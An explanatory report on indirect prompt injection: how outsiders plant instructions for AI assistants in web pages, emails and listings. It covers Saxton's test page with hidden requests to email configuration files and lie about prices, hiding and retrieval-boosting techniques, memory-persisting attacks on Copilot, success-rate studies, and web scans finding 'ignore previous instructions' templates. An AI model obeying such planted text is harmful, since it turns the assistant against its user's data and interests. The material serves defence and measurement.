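# Outside content authors as attackers: people who reach AI assistants only through the text those assistants read

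## How text written by outsiders reaches a language model

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a product that uses a language model to answer questions or carry out tasks for a person. A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Much of what an assistant reads comes from someone other than its user, for example when it summarises a web page, sorts an inbox or reviews code. A content author is a person or organisation that writes such text and has no other access to the assistant.

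A content author can plant an instruction to the model in a web page, an email, a shared document or a comment in a program's source code. If the model follows the planted instruction, instead of or as well as doing what its user asked, the author has steered the assistant without using it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of prompt injection by someone other than the user. The term "prompt injection" was then less than a year old, and people pictured the attacker as a user who typed something to override a chatbot's instructions. Microsoft had just built a chatbot into its Bing search engine and given its Edge browser a sidebar in which the model could read the page on screen. Greshake and colleagues showed that instructions on such a page affected the model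 even when the person viewing the page could not see them. They also attacked code-completion tools and some test applications they had built on GPT-4. These demonstrations show that the attack can work, but they used the products of early 2023 and reported no success rates, so they are weak evidence of how readily a current assistant would follow such instructions.

### From the page to the assistant

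Adrian Saxton's *Hidden prompts in web content* (2026) describes a small test that shows the whole path. In September 2026 Saxton, who runs a system of several AI agents at home, published a fake council web page about bin collections and then asked his system about the bins.

The first step is placing the text. Saxton's page looked ordinary. It gave the yearly price (£52, plus £40 for anyone who wanted a second bin) and the collection day, which was Tuesday for the northern half of the district and Thursday for the southern half. Among these facts he put six instructions for any AI that read the page. Five were out of a human reader's sight:

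- an HTML comment, which is a note in the page's code that browsers do not display
- a block with a style rule that tells the browser not to show it
- white text on a white background
- the alt text of an image, meaning the description that stands in for the picture
- an element one pixel in size

The sixth was a visible note to AI assistants. Together, the six contained requests for the reader to write a file, run a command, create a task, email Saxton's configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell him the subscription was free.

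Next, an assistant has to retrieve the text, and Saxton's question about bins was enough to make that happen. Greshake and colleagues call this kind of delivery passive, because the author publishes something and waits for a search or a curious user to bring it to the assistant. In active delivery the author sends the text, for instance by emailing someone whose assistant reads their inbox. Users can also copy the text from a website into a chat themselves.

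Software then converts the page to plain text. Saxton's extractors kept the page's text elements and discarded the rest, so two of the six instructions, the HTML comment and the alt text, never reached a model. The other four did, including the white text and the invisible block, because an extractor of this kind does not apply the page's styling. All four looked no different from the collection days in the extracted text. What gets through depends on the product. Some assistants have a smaller model summarise a page first, while others give the main model the full text. But how a page looks in a browser is a poor guide to what the model receives.

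The extracted text joins the context, the single sequence of text that a model reads before it responds. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published account of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system for OpenAI's own messages, developer for the company that built the application, user, assistant, and tool for the output of a program such as a browser. To get a page, the model generates a message addressed to the browser tool. The application appends the tool's response as a new tool message and runs the model again. Software cuts each message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before passing it to the model. Standing instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page follow one another in the same sequence.

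The model generates a continuation of that stream. In a plain chatbot this is an answer, but in an agent, an assistant that can take actions such as sending email or running code, it may be another tool call. The application executes the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, so a passage the agent reads early can influence many later steps.

Saxton asked his question by three routes: from his phone, from a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. All three gave the right prices and days, listed the four surviving instructions as untrusted text and did not act on them. When he checked afterwards, he found no new file, task, email or agent. This is a good result, but it comes from one page and one home system, and a request to email configuration files to a stranger is among the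 easiest attacks to recognise. Saxton does not rely on the model's choice to refuse, which he calls "a behaviour, not a control", because the next page will use other words.

### Why the model has no reliable marker

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a field on a website, and the database runs it. The fix is the parameterised query, which passes the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database can never treat the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such fix is available for language models. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, without the separation a database makes between instructions and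 data.

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes how every token in the context passes through the same attention mechanism, the calculation by which a model combines information from different positions in the text. That calculation has no built-in way to distinguish instructions from quotations. Models learn to tell them apart during training, from position, formatting and statistical patterns.

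Role labels are the main attempt to show a model how much authority each piece of text has. OpenAI ranks its own root rules first, then system, developer and user messages, then default guidelines. Tool outputs and quoted text come last, under the heading "No Authority", and the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranked source delegates authority to them. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully meet this training target. It reported in 2026 that models trained to rank conflicting instructions by trust level became more robust to injections in tool outputs. This behaviour is still learned, and operators (the organisations that build and run assistants) sometimes undermine it. The programmer Simon Willison noted in September 2025 that vulnerable applications often join untrusted content into the user's own message, which gives that content the user's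 label.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much role labels count inside a model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which label a passage had carried. Because the words were the same every time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models, the classifier still gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88%, and "tool" never more than 20%, because the models' internal activity reflected the style of the text rather than its label.

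This affected behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most. Ye and colleagues conclude that models which resist injections do so mainly by recognising familiar attacks rather than by tracking who wrote what. They tested moderate-sized models, so the largest may do better. Saxton's result fits either explanation, since his assistants could have spotted the four instructions by their source or by their suspicious content.

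The same confusion occurs without an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models on 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes a text and types a stray remark on the line below it. The remark ended up in the edited text between 7.7% and 66.7% of the time, depending on the model. One model turned a user's complaint about sleeping badly into a sentence of the technical question it was editing. A blank line before the remark produced no significant improvement in any model. Explicit markers around the pasted text lowered the rate in 19 of the 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, where it fell from 19% to 2%. Adding an instruction to leave out everything outside the markers brought Opus to zero but left one smaller model at 12%. This error is the reverse of an injection, because the model treats the user's words as data.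 The results suggest that markers are worth using, though an honest remark is an easier test than a text by someone who wants to be mistaken for the user.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that better training alone cannot close the gap completely. Their argument begins with a guessing problem. Suppose an observer sees one internal representation from the model and must say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate that any method can reach is

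P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ, from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible observer still errs 5% of the time. Only complete separation brings the error to zero.

Overlap is certain for single tokens, because the word "write" enters the model as the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, each representation also reflects the surrounding text. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there rather than derive it, though measurements by Ye and colleagues make it plausible. The rest of the proof has two parts. Untrusted tokens feed into the same calculation that decides on refusals and tool calls, and a finite amount of training cannot certify the model's behaviour for the unlimited number of ways to encode the same content. No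 mechanism working only inside this shared calculation can therefore guarantee perfect prevention. The theorem does not establish how often a well-trained model will fail, and failures might be rare.

It also doesn't apply to some designs: models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate components, models whose attention structurally blocks the path from one to the other, and systems in which an outside program decides which actions are allowed. Saxton built a system of the last kind, in which a small program checks every tool call before it runs. Once a web page has entered the context, the program blocks any call that would write, send or execute something. David C recommends similar safeguards. He says designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that someone without them can trick into acting on their behalf, and should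 limit what it can do when that happens.

### Who can influence an assistant

It helps to separate four roles. The user types requests. The operator writes the assistant's standing instructions and decides which tools it has. A supplier provides the model or a tool, such as a plug-in, that the operator builds on. The content author only writes text that the assistant comes across. A company can hold more than one role. OpenAI, for example, supplies the model behind ChatGPT and operates the product.

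The first three have a recognised claim on the assistant's behaviour, or at least a relationship with someone who does. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, names three "principals" in the constitution it published for its models in January 2026: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models, and end users. Content authors are not on the list, though many of them want nothing improper. For example, one of the real sources that Saxton assessed in autumn 2026 was a software vendor's documentation that told any AI reading it to fetch an index file first.

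*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly distinguishes attackers of generative AI by what they control.

| NIST's term | What the attacker controls | Main attacks | Role closest to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Part of the data a model learns from | Data poisoning | Supplier of data |
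| Model control | The model's parameters | Model poisoning, removal of refusals | Supplier of the model |
| Query access | What goes in as a request | Direct prompt injection, theft of prompts or models | User |
| Resource control | Documents or pages the model ingests while running | Indirect prompt injection | Content author |

The same web page can be used for data poisoning or indirect prompt injection. In data poisoning, a developer collects the page for training, so its author may influence the model itself and everyone who later uses it. Indirect prompt injection leaves the model unchanged, and the page has an effect only when an assistant reads it.

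Direct and indirect injection differ in who the attacker is. In direct injection, the attacker is the primary user, who may want forbidden output or a look at the operator's instructions. In indirect injection, which NIST catalogues as NISTAML.015, the attacker is a third party, and the victim is often the user. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the problem to generative models combining the data and instruction channels, and they list at least three aims an attacker might have. The first is to damage availability, for example by setting the model a long, pointless task before it answers. The second is to damage integrity, through false summaries, links to fraudulent sites or an agent that does the attacker's task. The third is to breach privacy by making the assistant pass on what it can read. The taxonomy has a fourth aim, misuse, which is getting a model to produce what its owner forbids.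 Its index lists direct but not indirect injection under misuse, which makes sense because the person who wants forbidden output is usually the user.

Classifying prompt injections by attacker usually gives the same result as classifying them by channel. The results differ when a user copies a passage from a website and pastes it into a chat without noticing the instruction inside. The model receives that instruction as part of a user message, with a user's authority. The injection is still indirect, because the attacker is whoever wrote the website text, but a defence that treats only tool outputs as untrusted would not stop it.

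## What a content author can do, what it costs and why it is hard to trace

A person who plants text for other people's assistants usually works with little information. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) define this attacker as a legitimate participant in the setting where an agent works, such as a vendor, a buyer or a contributor to an open-source project. The attacker can write only in the one source their role normally gives them, and must finish before the agent starts. They know what is public about how the setting works and which decisions are likely to involve their text.

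They lack nearly everything else:

- knowledge of the exact task the user will set
- control over the user's request and the operator's standing instructions, which they usually cannot read either
- sight of the model's reasoning, or any means of intercepting its tool calls
- other participants' private data, and internal records closed to their role
- any say over whether or when an agent reads the text

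Usually they get no feedback. A seller who plants an instruction in a product listing will not hear that an assistant ignored it.

But knowing what kind of decision the agent makes can be enough. In one refund dispute that Zhang and colleagues built as a case, the platform's order record supports a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence falsely states that the system cannot process this dispute below $1,074.99. The buyer does not need to see the agent's instructions or give the agent a new task, because an agent that settles disputes will already read the evidence and choose an amount.

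Zhang and colleagues therefore define planted text as an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. This definition is wider than the usual one because the text doesn't have to contain an instruction. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, a false damage claim would be ordinary misinformation, since the buyer is the right source for that.

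Many published tests give the attacker more than a real content author would have. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear and knew the exact action they had to cause. A real author would first have to find out details such as the names of the agent's tools or the identifier of a particular email. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

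### What the author decides and what the system decides

The same sentence can be an attack in one setting and a legitimate request in another. Suppose a document contains an instruction to send the completed report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has been hijacked if the user wanted a summary, but has done its job if the user asked it to follow the document's instructions. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) use this example in *The Devil is in the Context* to argue that a prompt injection cannot be classified from its text alone. Their taxonomy has nine dimensions, each with two possible values.

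| Dimension | Possible values | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted source | The system's trust policy |
| Fragmentation | One passage or several that work together | The author's text |
| Visibility | Visible or hidden | The text and the view in which the user inspects it |
| Interpretability | Readable as it stands, or only after decoding | The text, for a given reader |
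| Conditionality | Always active, or active only if a condition holds | The author's text |
| Agent state | One-off effect or lasting change to the agent | The text and what the agent retains between tasks |
| Topic relation | Off or on the user's topic | The text and the user's task |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions occur, or only their content | The text, the user's task and the available actions |
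| Original task | Disrupted or preserved | The text and the user's task |

The content author has sole control over only fragmentation, interpretability and conditionality. An author who writes "email this invoice to me" cannot give the agent the ability to send email, and cannot know whether the user will ask about invoices.

An author can partly get around this by making an instruction conditional. An instruction that applies only if the user asks to pay an invoice stays inactive during every other task and is on topic whenever it takes effect. An author can also exploit the assistant's memory. In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Chang, Nikolić and colleagues classify, a document about Albert Einstein led the assistant to summarise it correctly and ask whether the summary was helpful. Any yes or no then caused Copilot to store a malicious rule, which influenced later conversations.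 The author chose the condition, but the effect could last only because a document could influence Copilot's memory.

### Five positions, from most to least control

A site operator controls everything the server returns, including parts of a page that browsers do not display. The operator can change the text at any time, show AI visitors a different version from the one people see, and check the server's logs for visits from known AI crawlers. The logs give operators more feedback than most content authors get. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of an October 2025 crawl of the public web and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions. Site operators had introduced 80.6% of them. More than half of the operators' instructions were in HTTP headers, the lines a server sends before the page. One server setting can add such a line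 to every page on a site.

Sellers and job advertisers control a listing on someone else's platform. The platform decides which fields exist and may strip formatting, but the listing sits where a shopping or recruitment assistant would look. Listings and similar contributions held 17.6% of the instructions, on only 25 sites. Commenters control a small part of a shared page, and a moderator can delete their comments. Comments and other user posts held 1.8%. These shares show where people plant instructions, which is not necessarily where planting works best.

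An email sender controls a single message but chooses who receives it. A code contributor can write in files, comments and descriptions of proposed changes, though a reviewer usually checks them. Both have less control over their medium than a site operator does. But the assistants that read their text tend to have more valuable access, such as to a private inbox or a command line. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) note in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that the outcome of an injection depends on the application's permissions and tools. The attacker with the least control over the medium may therefore still be the most dangerous.

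### Reach

McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, divides a planted instruction into seven components. Five belong to the text:

- innocent-looking cover text, such as a bug report
- concealment, such as invisible characters
- a context break, which makes the model treat what follows as a new instruction
- privilege escalation, which either gets around the model's refusals or steers permissions the agent already has
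- the payload, meaning the act the author wants

The remaining two are the delivery route into the system and the return channel, which carries results back to the author. Both belong to the surroundings. An attack that only needs to destroy or distort something has no return channel. The model suits planted commands better than the false refund claim above, which contains no context break and reads like ordinary evidence.

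An attempt can fail at several of these points, and a simple formula puts the main ones together:

expected successes = N × r × p × c

N is the number of tasks, over some period, for which an assistant might consult the source, and r is the chance that it retrieves the planted text. The compliance rate, p, is the chance that the model then follows the text's instructions, and c is the chance that the assistant has the access the payload needs.

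**Retrieval (r).** If a user opens the page, or an assistant reads every new email, r is close to 1. It can be close to zero when a system picks a few documents out of a large collection. Such a system commonly converts the query and each document into a list of numbers called an embedding. It scores each document by the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the query's, and passes the highest-scoring few to the model. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested planted text in 11 standard collections. Natural queries never retrieved ordinary planted text, because genuine documents on the subject always scored higher.

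They then put a short string, as little as ten tokens long, in front of the planted text. Its only purpose was to raise the score

f(x) = sim(E(q), E(x ‖ D))

where q is the query, D the planted text, x the added string, E the embedding model and sim the cosine similarity. Their program samples a batch of candidate strings, keeps the best, and samples the next batch from a distribution shifted towards them. This needs only the ordinary paid access to the embedding model that any developer can buy. Retrieval rose to nearly 100%.

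The result depends on the content author guessing the query and having access to the right embedding model. It should work less well on public search engines, which also rank pages on other signals. An author who cannot guess the query may be able to cover several possible ones. McHugh describes an attack on Copilot in which one long email repeated its instructions under many topic headings.

**Compliance (p) and access (c).** The values for p come from the scan by Khodayari and colleagues, which tested 13 models summarising web pages. On average, the models complied 0.2% of the time when given the raw server response, 1.1% when given HTML code or a structured snapshot of the page, and 3.9% when given plain text. There seems to be no good public estimate for c, so the last column below assumes 10%. All figures are for 10,000 reads (N × r = 10,000).

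| What the model received | p | Expected successes if c = 1 | Expected successes if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw server response | 0.2% | 20 | 2 |
| HTML or snapshot | 1.1% | 110 | 11 |
| Plain text | 3.9% | 390 | 39 |

The c = 1 column fits an author who wants a slanted summary, since any assistant that can answer can give a slanted answer. The c = 0.1 column is closer to the case of an author who wants private files, though the true figure could be far lower.

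These numbers are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The 0.2% rests on about three successes in 1,300 runs. The averages also mix very different models. On plain text, small models complied 8.0% of the time and the other groups between 2.4% and 3.4%. Multiplying averages is correct only if the factors are unrelated, and they probably aren't. If cheap summarising tools run on small models and have few permissions, then for anything beyond a false answer, the reads with the highest p will have the lowest c, and the formula will overstate the danger.

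### Repeated attempts

An author who gets k independent attempts, each with the same chance p, succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 1.1%, the formula gives a 67% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. But attempts on one model are not independent, and the measured figures are well below what the formula predicts.

Three sources allow a comparison. Anthropic published results in July 2026 for several models on an external benchmark of indirect injections. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes repeating five attacks 25 times each on a 2024 model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives older figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The last column is calculated from the formula.

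| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The main reason is that p varies between situations. Suppose a certain kind of attack never works on a model in half of all situations, and works 10% of the time in the other half. The average is 5%, and the formula gives a 99.4% chance of success within a hundred attempts. The true figure is 50%, because in the first half the attack fails however many times it is tried. Using an average p this way can only overstate the chance of at least one success.

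In Anthropic's tests of computer use, in which a model operates a screen, mouse and keyboard, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on Claude Opus 5 in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If those successes had been spread at random across the scenarios, about nine of the 14 would have had at least one.

For a content author, the k attempts may be k people whose assistants read the same page. Many of those assistants run the same model with the same standing instructions, so a text that works or fails on one will probably do the same on the others. This doesn't change the expected number of successes, but it makes the actual number vary more. At a success rate of 1.1%, the expected number from 10,000 reads is 110, but nearly all of those might come from one weak product, and an author whose readers do not use that product might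 get none.

### Cost, and the claim that one source scales for free

Brodt and colleagues write that indirect injection "scales independently of attacker effort", because a single poisoned resource can compromise every user whose application retrieves it. McHugh repeats the claim but notes that text no system retrieves has no effect.

Posting a comment or sending an email costs an attacker almost nothing. The text then stays in place without further work, and each additional read by an assistant costs the attacker practically nothing. Khodayari and colleagues found archived copies from a year earlier for some of the affected pages, and 65.8% of those pages already contained a planted instruction.

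Writing text that works takes more effort. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of the 13 models, they succeeded about once in 200. The participants could see the agent's responses and had more information than a real author would. An author can get some of the same practice by using their own account to test drafts on the same assistant.

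An author can reuse some of the work that goes into an attack. Some strategies in the competition worked in 21 of its 41 scenarios and across several families of models. CAISI staff, working with the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote new attacks for a simulated office environment and raised the success rate from 11% to 81% on tasks they had set aside. The same attacks worked in simulated travel, banking and chat environments. So detailed knowledge of the target helps, but an author may succeed without it.

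The claim is wrong about "every user", because at the compliance rates above, between 96% and 99.8% of reads have no effect. Reaching more readers can also take effort. The optimised strings of Chang, Bao and colleagues cost as little as $0.21 each, but each one targets a single query, so covering a thousand queries would cost at least $210, and someone would have to think of the queries. That is cheap, but the cost grows with reach. Khodayari and colleagues also found that planted instructions were relatively rare on the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated on those ranked between 100,000 and 1,000,000, where N is presumably small. Job boards and shopping sites were among the exceptions.

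Models also change, so an author who wants to keep up has to write new text. On the benchmark in the table, the success rate of a single attempt fell from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.2% for its successor. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls that model the company's most robust so far on the same kind of test. The scaling claim therefore holds for additional readers of the same kind, but each new topic, application or generation of models may need new work.

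### Why authors are hard to trace

A content author never logs in to the assistant, so the assistant's operator has no account, payment record or conversation of theirs to examine. At best, the operator has a log of the user's session that includes the address of the page or message the model read. An investigator then has to find out who wrote that page or message.

Often nobody will try to trace an attack, because nobody has noticed it. In 34 of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, which suggests that they can be hidden in this way. Many agents record their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these records are too long and complicated for most users to check. If the planted text has changed the agent's memory, the harm may occur in a later session in which the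 agent never opens the original source.

The evidence may also have disappeared. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions embedded in ordinary page elements were gone. Some listings had expired, some forms had changed, and some sites may have shown automated browsers a different version. If a site operator shows the planted text only to AI agents, an investigator may see a harmless page. Investigators may be able to use the Internet Archive, which had earlier copies of 89% to 95% of the affected pages from the web crawl, depending on the date, although its crawler could also miss text intended only for AI agents.

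Content authors can be traced, though it is unclear how often investigators identify them. Site operators usually leave domain, hosting and payment records. Sellers have platform accounts and need somewhere to receive payment, and code contributors have accounts with a public history. Commenters and email senders can more easily use a throwaway address. Even a good record may point to the wrong person, since an attacker can break into someone else's website or account and plant the text there.

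The aim of an attack can also help identify its author. An attacker who wants to steal data or money has to specify where to send it, and that address or account is a lead. If the attacker only wants to spoil or slant an answer, nothing has to be sent back, so the best lead may be whoever benefits. For example, an instruction to recommend a product suggests that its seller wrote it, although a rival could have planted it to get the seller banned.

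## Scans of the public web for instructions addressed to AI

The most direct way to learn how often people plant instructions is to search a large collection of web pages for them. Nearly all the scans so far have used Common Crawl, a public archive that releases snapshots of two to three billion pages each. Its crawler, which fetches pages automatically, finds them through earlier crawls, site maps and news feeds. A scan of this archive can show who plants instructions, where they put them and roughly what they want, but not whether an assistant ever read a given page, so it is weak evidence about harm.

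### Searching half of a monthly crawl

Khodayari and colleagues ran the largest scan with a published method. They collected known injection phrases from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then swapped in synonyms to produce variants, for a total of 3,963 phrases. They searched 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (named web servers, such as www.example.com), which made up half of the October 2025 crawl. Although the search algorithm looks for all the phrases in one pass through each page, the collection took about four weeks on 50 parallel workers.

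This produced 27,860 matches on 999 hosts. Many were tutorials, news articles or code samples that only discussed prompt injection. Two reviewers sorted the matches, judging similar ones in groups, and kept those that worked as instructions to an automated reader. They cross-checked 200 entries from each reviewer's share and settled disagreements by discussion. This left the 12,075 confirmed instructions, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

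They counted every match in an HTTP header as genuine without review, because such wording doesn't belong in a standard header. These made up 5,408 of the 12,075 they counted as genuine. They reviewed the other 22,452 matches and accepted 6,667, or 30%, so a phrase search without review would have overstated the number in page text more than threefold.

On these figures, about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000 contained a planted instruction that the search could detect. An assistant that opened archived pages at random and followed 3.9% of the instructions it met, the average for plain text in the same researchers' trial, would follow one about every 3.2 million pages. Real assistants do not choose pages at random, and one that reads job advertisements all day would probably meet far more planted instructions.

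Khodayari and colleagues also queried Censys and Shodan, search engines that find internet-connected servers mainly by scanning numerical addresses instead of following links. This added 3,312 instructions and brought the total to 15,387, on 2,042 hosts. The added instructions show more of the variety but can't be used to estimate frequency, because the researchers searched for servers that matched their phrases. For example, 51.2% of the combined collection was in HTTP headers, compared with 45% in Common Crawl alone. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) advises readers to treat the 51.2% figure as a property of the combined collection.

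### How many people are behind the instructions

Three kinds of author wrote the instructions found in Common Crawl. Most of these instructions were in first-party content, meaning text put on a site by whoever runs it.

| Author | Instructions | Share | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site operators | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 |
| Platform contributors, such as sellers and job advertisers | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 |
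| Commenters and other users who post | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 |

Each group's share depends on whether instructions, hosts or authors are counted. Commenters wrote 1.8% of the instructions, but these were on 28% of the affected hosts. The site operators' 9,731 instructions came from 179 hosts, so fewer than 200 people or organisations probably wrote them, and some repeated a line on every page. Different people often write the listings on a platform. If most of the 2,058 listing pages had different authors, sellers and job advertisers would outnumber site operators by about ten to one. The real ratio is probably lower, since one seller can post many listings.

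Much of the wording is also repeated. Khodayari and colleagues grouped instructions into templates when they differed in only a few words. They found 363 templates across the combined collection, and 54 of these cover 95% of instances. The most common is an instruction for the model to drop its earlier instructions and return random numbers, which appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts.

Most of the other leading templates appear on very few sites. Six of the top ten account for 5,455 instances, over a third of the collection, on at most 11 hosts. The paper's per-host counts imply that the 16 hosts with the most instances hold at least 44% of the total.

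One template has the opposite pattern, appearing 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts, about half the hosts in the collection. It tells the model to return a fixed piece of text indefinitely. A header named X-LLM occurs almost equally often (1,022 times on 1,017 hosts), so the two are probably the same line, installed by a single piece of software or by one operator with many servers. There must have been far fewer than 15,387 separate decisions to plant something.

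Researchers disagree about what the repetition means. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's scan with work by the security firm Forcepoint. Neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint's researchers took shared templates across several domains as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues consider the practice routine by now but see no coordination in their data. Copying could explain much of the repetition, since a short line is easy to paste into a server's settings and might well reach 373 hosts without anyone organising it.

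### What the instructions ask for

To find out what authors wanted, Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instructions by meaning, and two researchers labelled each group. An instruction could have more than one label, so the rows below add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent objective | What the instruction typically asks for | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System disruption | Random or endless output, or (in 157 cases) a destructive command | 8,894 | 1,864 |
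| Data protection | No training on the page, or no reuse of personal details | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| AI bot identification | A telltale word or action that reveals an automated visitor | 3,096 | 245 |
| Generic override | A new task with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Reputation manipulation | Praise, citations, links or a high rating | 1,521 | 139 |
| Data exfiltration | The assistant's standing instructions, or secrets such as passwords | 13 | 10 |

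Attempts at theft were very rare. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 in the whole collection, and nine of them targeted only the assistant's standing instructions. The 157 destructive commands, such as those to delete a database or every file on a machine, were on 24 hosts. These commands might be serious if an agent had the necessary access, but the examples in the paper are crude and easy to recognise.

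The 1,521 attempts to manipulate reputation are more plausibly ordinary commercial behaviour. They include 1,040 promotions of a product or some content, 502 demands for a positive review and 48 attempts to promote a job candidate. Another 542 are instructions for the model to cite the page as an authority, but 541 of those seem to come from one host.

Two of the categories, data protection and bot identification, consist of defensive prompts, which are instructions that website owners address to AI systems to restrict, redirect or detect them. Data protection divides into 2,141 instructions about personal information (on 1,501 hosts), 2,051 about copyright (on 357 hosts) and 151 aimed at social media bots. Of the bot identification instructions, 2,499 tell the AI system to include a particular word or phrase in its response, for instance in a job application. The remaining 598 or so, on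 only 18 hosts, are meant to make the visitor do something revealing, such as contacting an outside address.

Khodayari and colleagues class system disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two overlap heavily. One of their data-protection examples asks for random numbers and then sets terms for anyone who trains a model on the site. Their host counts imply that at least 1,593 of the 2,042 hosts fall into both categories. Since 1,389 hosts have only one instruction each, at least 940 of those instructions must have both labels. Disruption also mainly targets crawlers and data scrapers, so much of what the table calls disruption is probably site owners resisting scraping, and it would be a mistake to read 8,894 as a count of attacks on users.

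The paper also reports that 99% of the instructions try to replace the model's current task outright, and 43% add language meant to switch off its restrictions. The 99% figure is partly a result of the method, because many of the 3,963 search phrases are variants of "ignore previous instructions", and searching for these will mostly find text that contains them. The figure therefore does not show that people seldom plant subtler instructions.

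### Where authors hide them and how long they last

About 70% of the instructions were in places that a browser never displays. These included 7,887 in headers, 1,996 in structured data (machine-readable descriptions, mostly for search engines), 675 in code comments and 221 in page metadata. The metadata often supplies the preview shown when someone shares a link, so an instruction there can also appear outside the page.

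The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. Khodayari and colleagues loaded those pages in an automated browser in January 2026 and could still inspect 2,939 of the instructions. They classed 2,703 of these (92%) as hidden and 236 as visible. The most common methods, often used together, were:

- text in nearly the same colour as its background (2,397)
- another element placed on top of the text (1,860)
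- a position outside the visible part of the window (1,802)
- a font size of one pixel or less (1,358)
- an element one pixel or less in width or height (851)

Some of this text may not be hidden on purpose, though one-pixel text probably is. The colour test counts text as hidden if its contrast ratio is below 4.5, the usual accessibility minimum for body text, so it includes pale grey text that most people can read. Visitors may also be able to reach some of the text outside the window by scrolling. The 92% is therefore best taken as an upper estimate.

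Of the affected Common Crawl pages with older copies in the Internet Archive, 93.1% already contained an instruction three months earlier, 77.3% six months earlier and 65.8% a year earlier.

These figures show the age of the instructions that existed in October 2025, but not how long a typical one survives, because they exclude any removed before then. They also don't show whether the practice is growing. The number of affected pages would have risen by about half during the year if nobody had removed an instruction from a page (1 ÷ 0.658 = 1.52), but would not have risen if removals had matched additions. A few large sites could also change the percentages substantially.

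### Do models obey what is actually out there?

For their summarising trial, Khodayari and colleagues used 100 of the instructions they had found, each worded differently, along with the pages they came from. Most experiments use attack text that researchers wrote. They tested each instruction on 13 models in four page formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and read every response to see whether the model had followed the instruction.

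The models obeyed in 81 runs, or 1.6%, and the rate varied widely by page format. Plain text is the page with its code stripped out, and a snapshot is a structured outline of the page as a browser renders it. HTML is the page's full code, and the raw response adds the headers. HTML and raw responses are much longer, and some models could not fit them into their context and produced no usable summary. These failed runs count as non-compliance, which makes the long formats look safer than they are. The last two columns below correct for this. One leaves out the failed runs, and the other assumes that the models would have complied in them as often as in plain-text runs.

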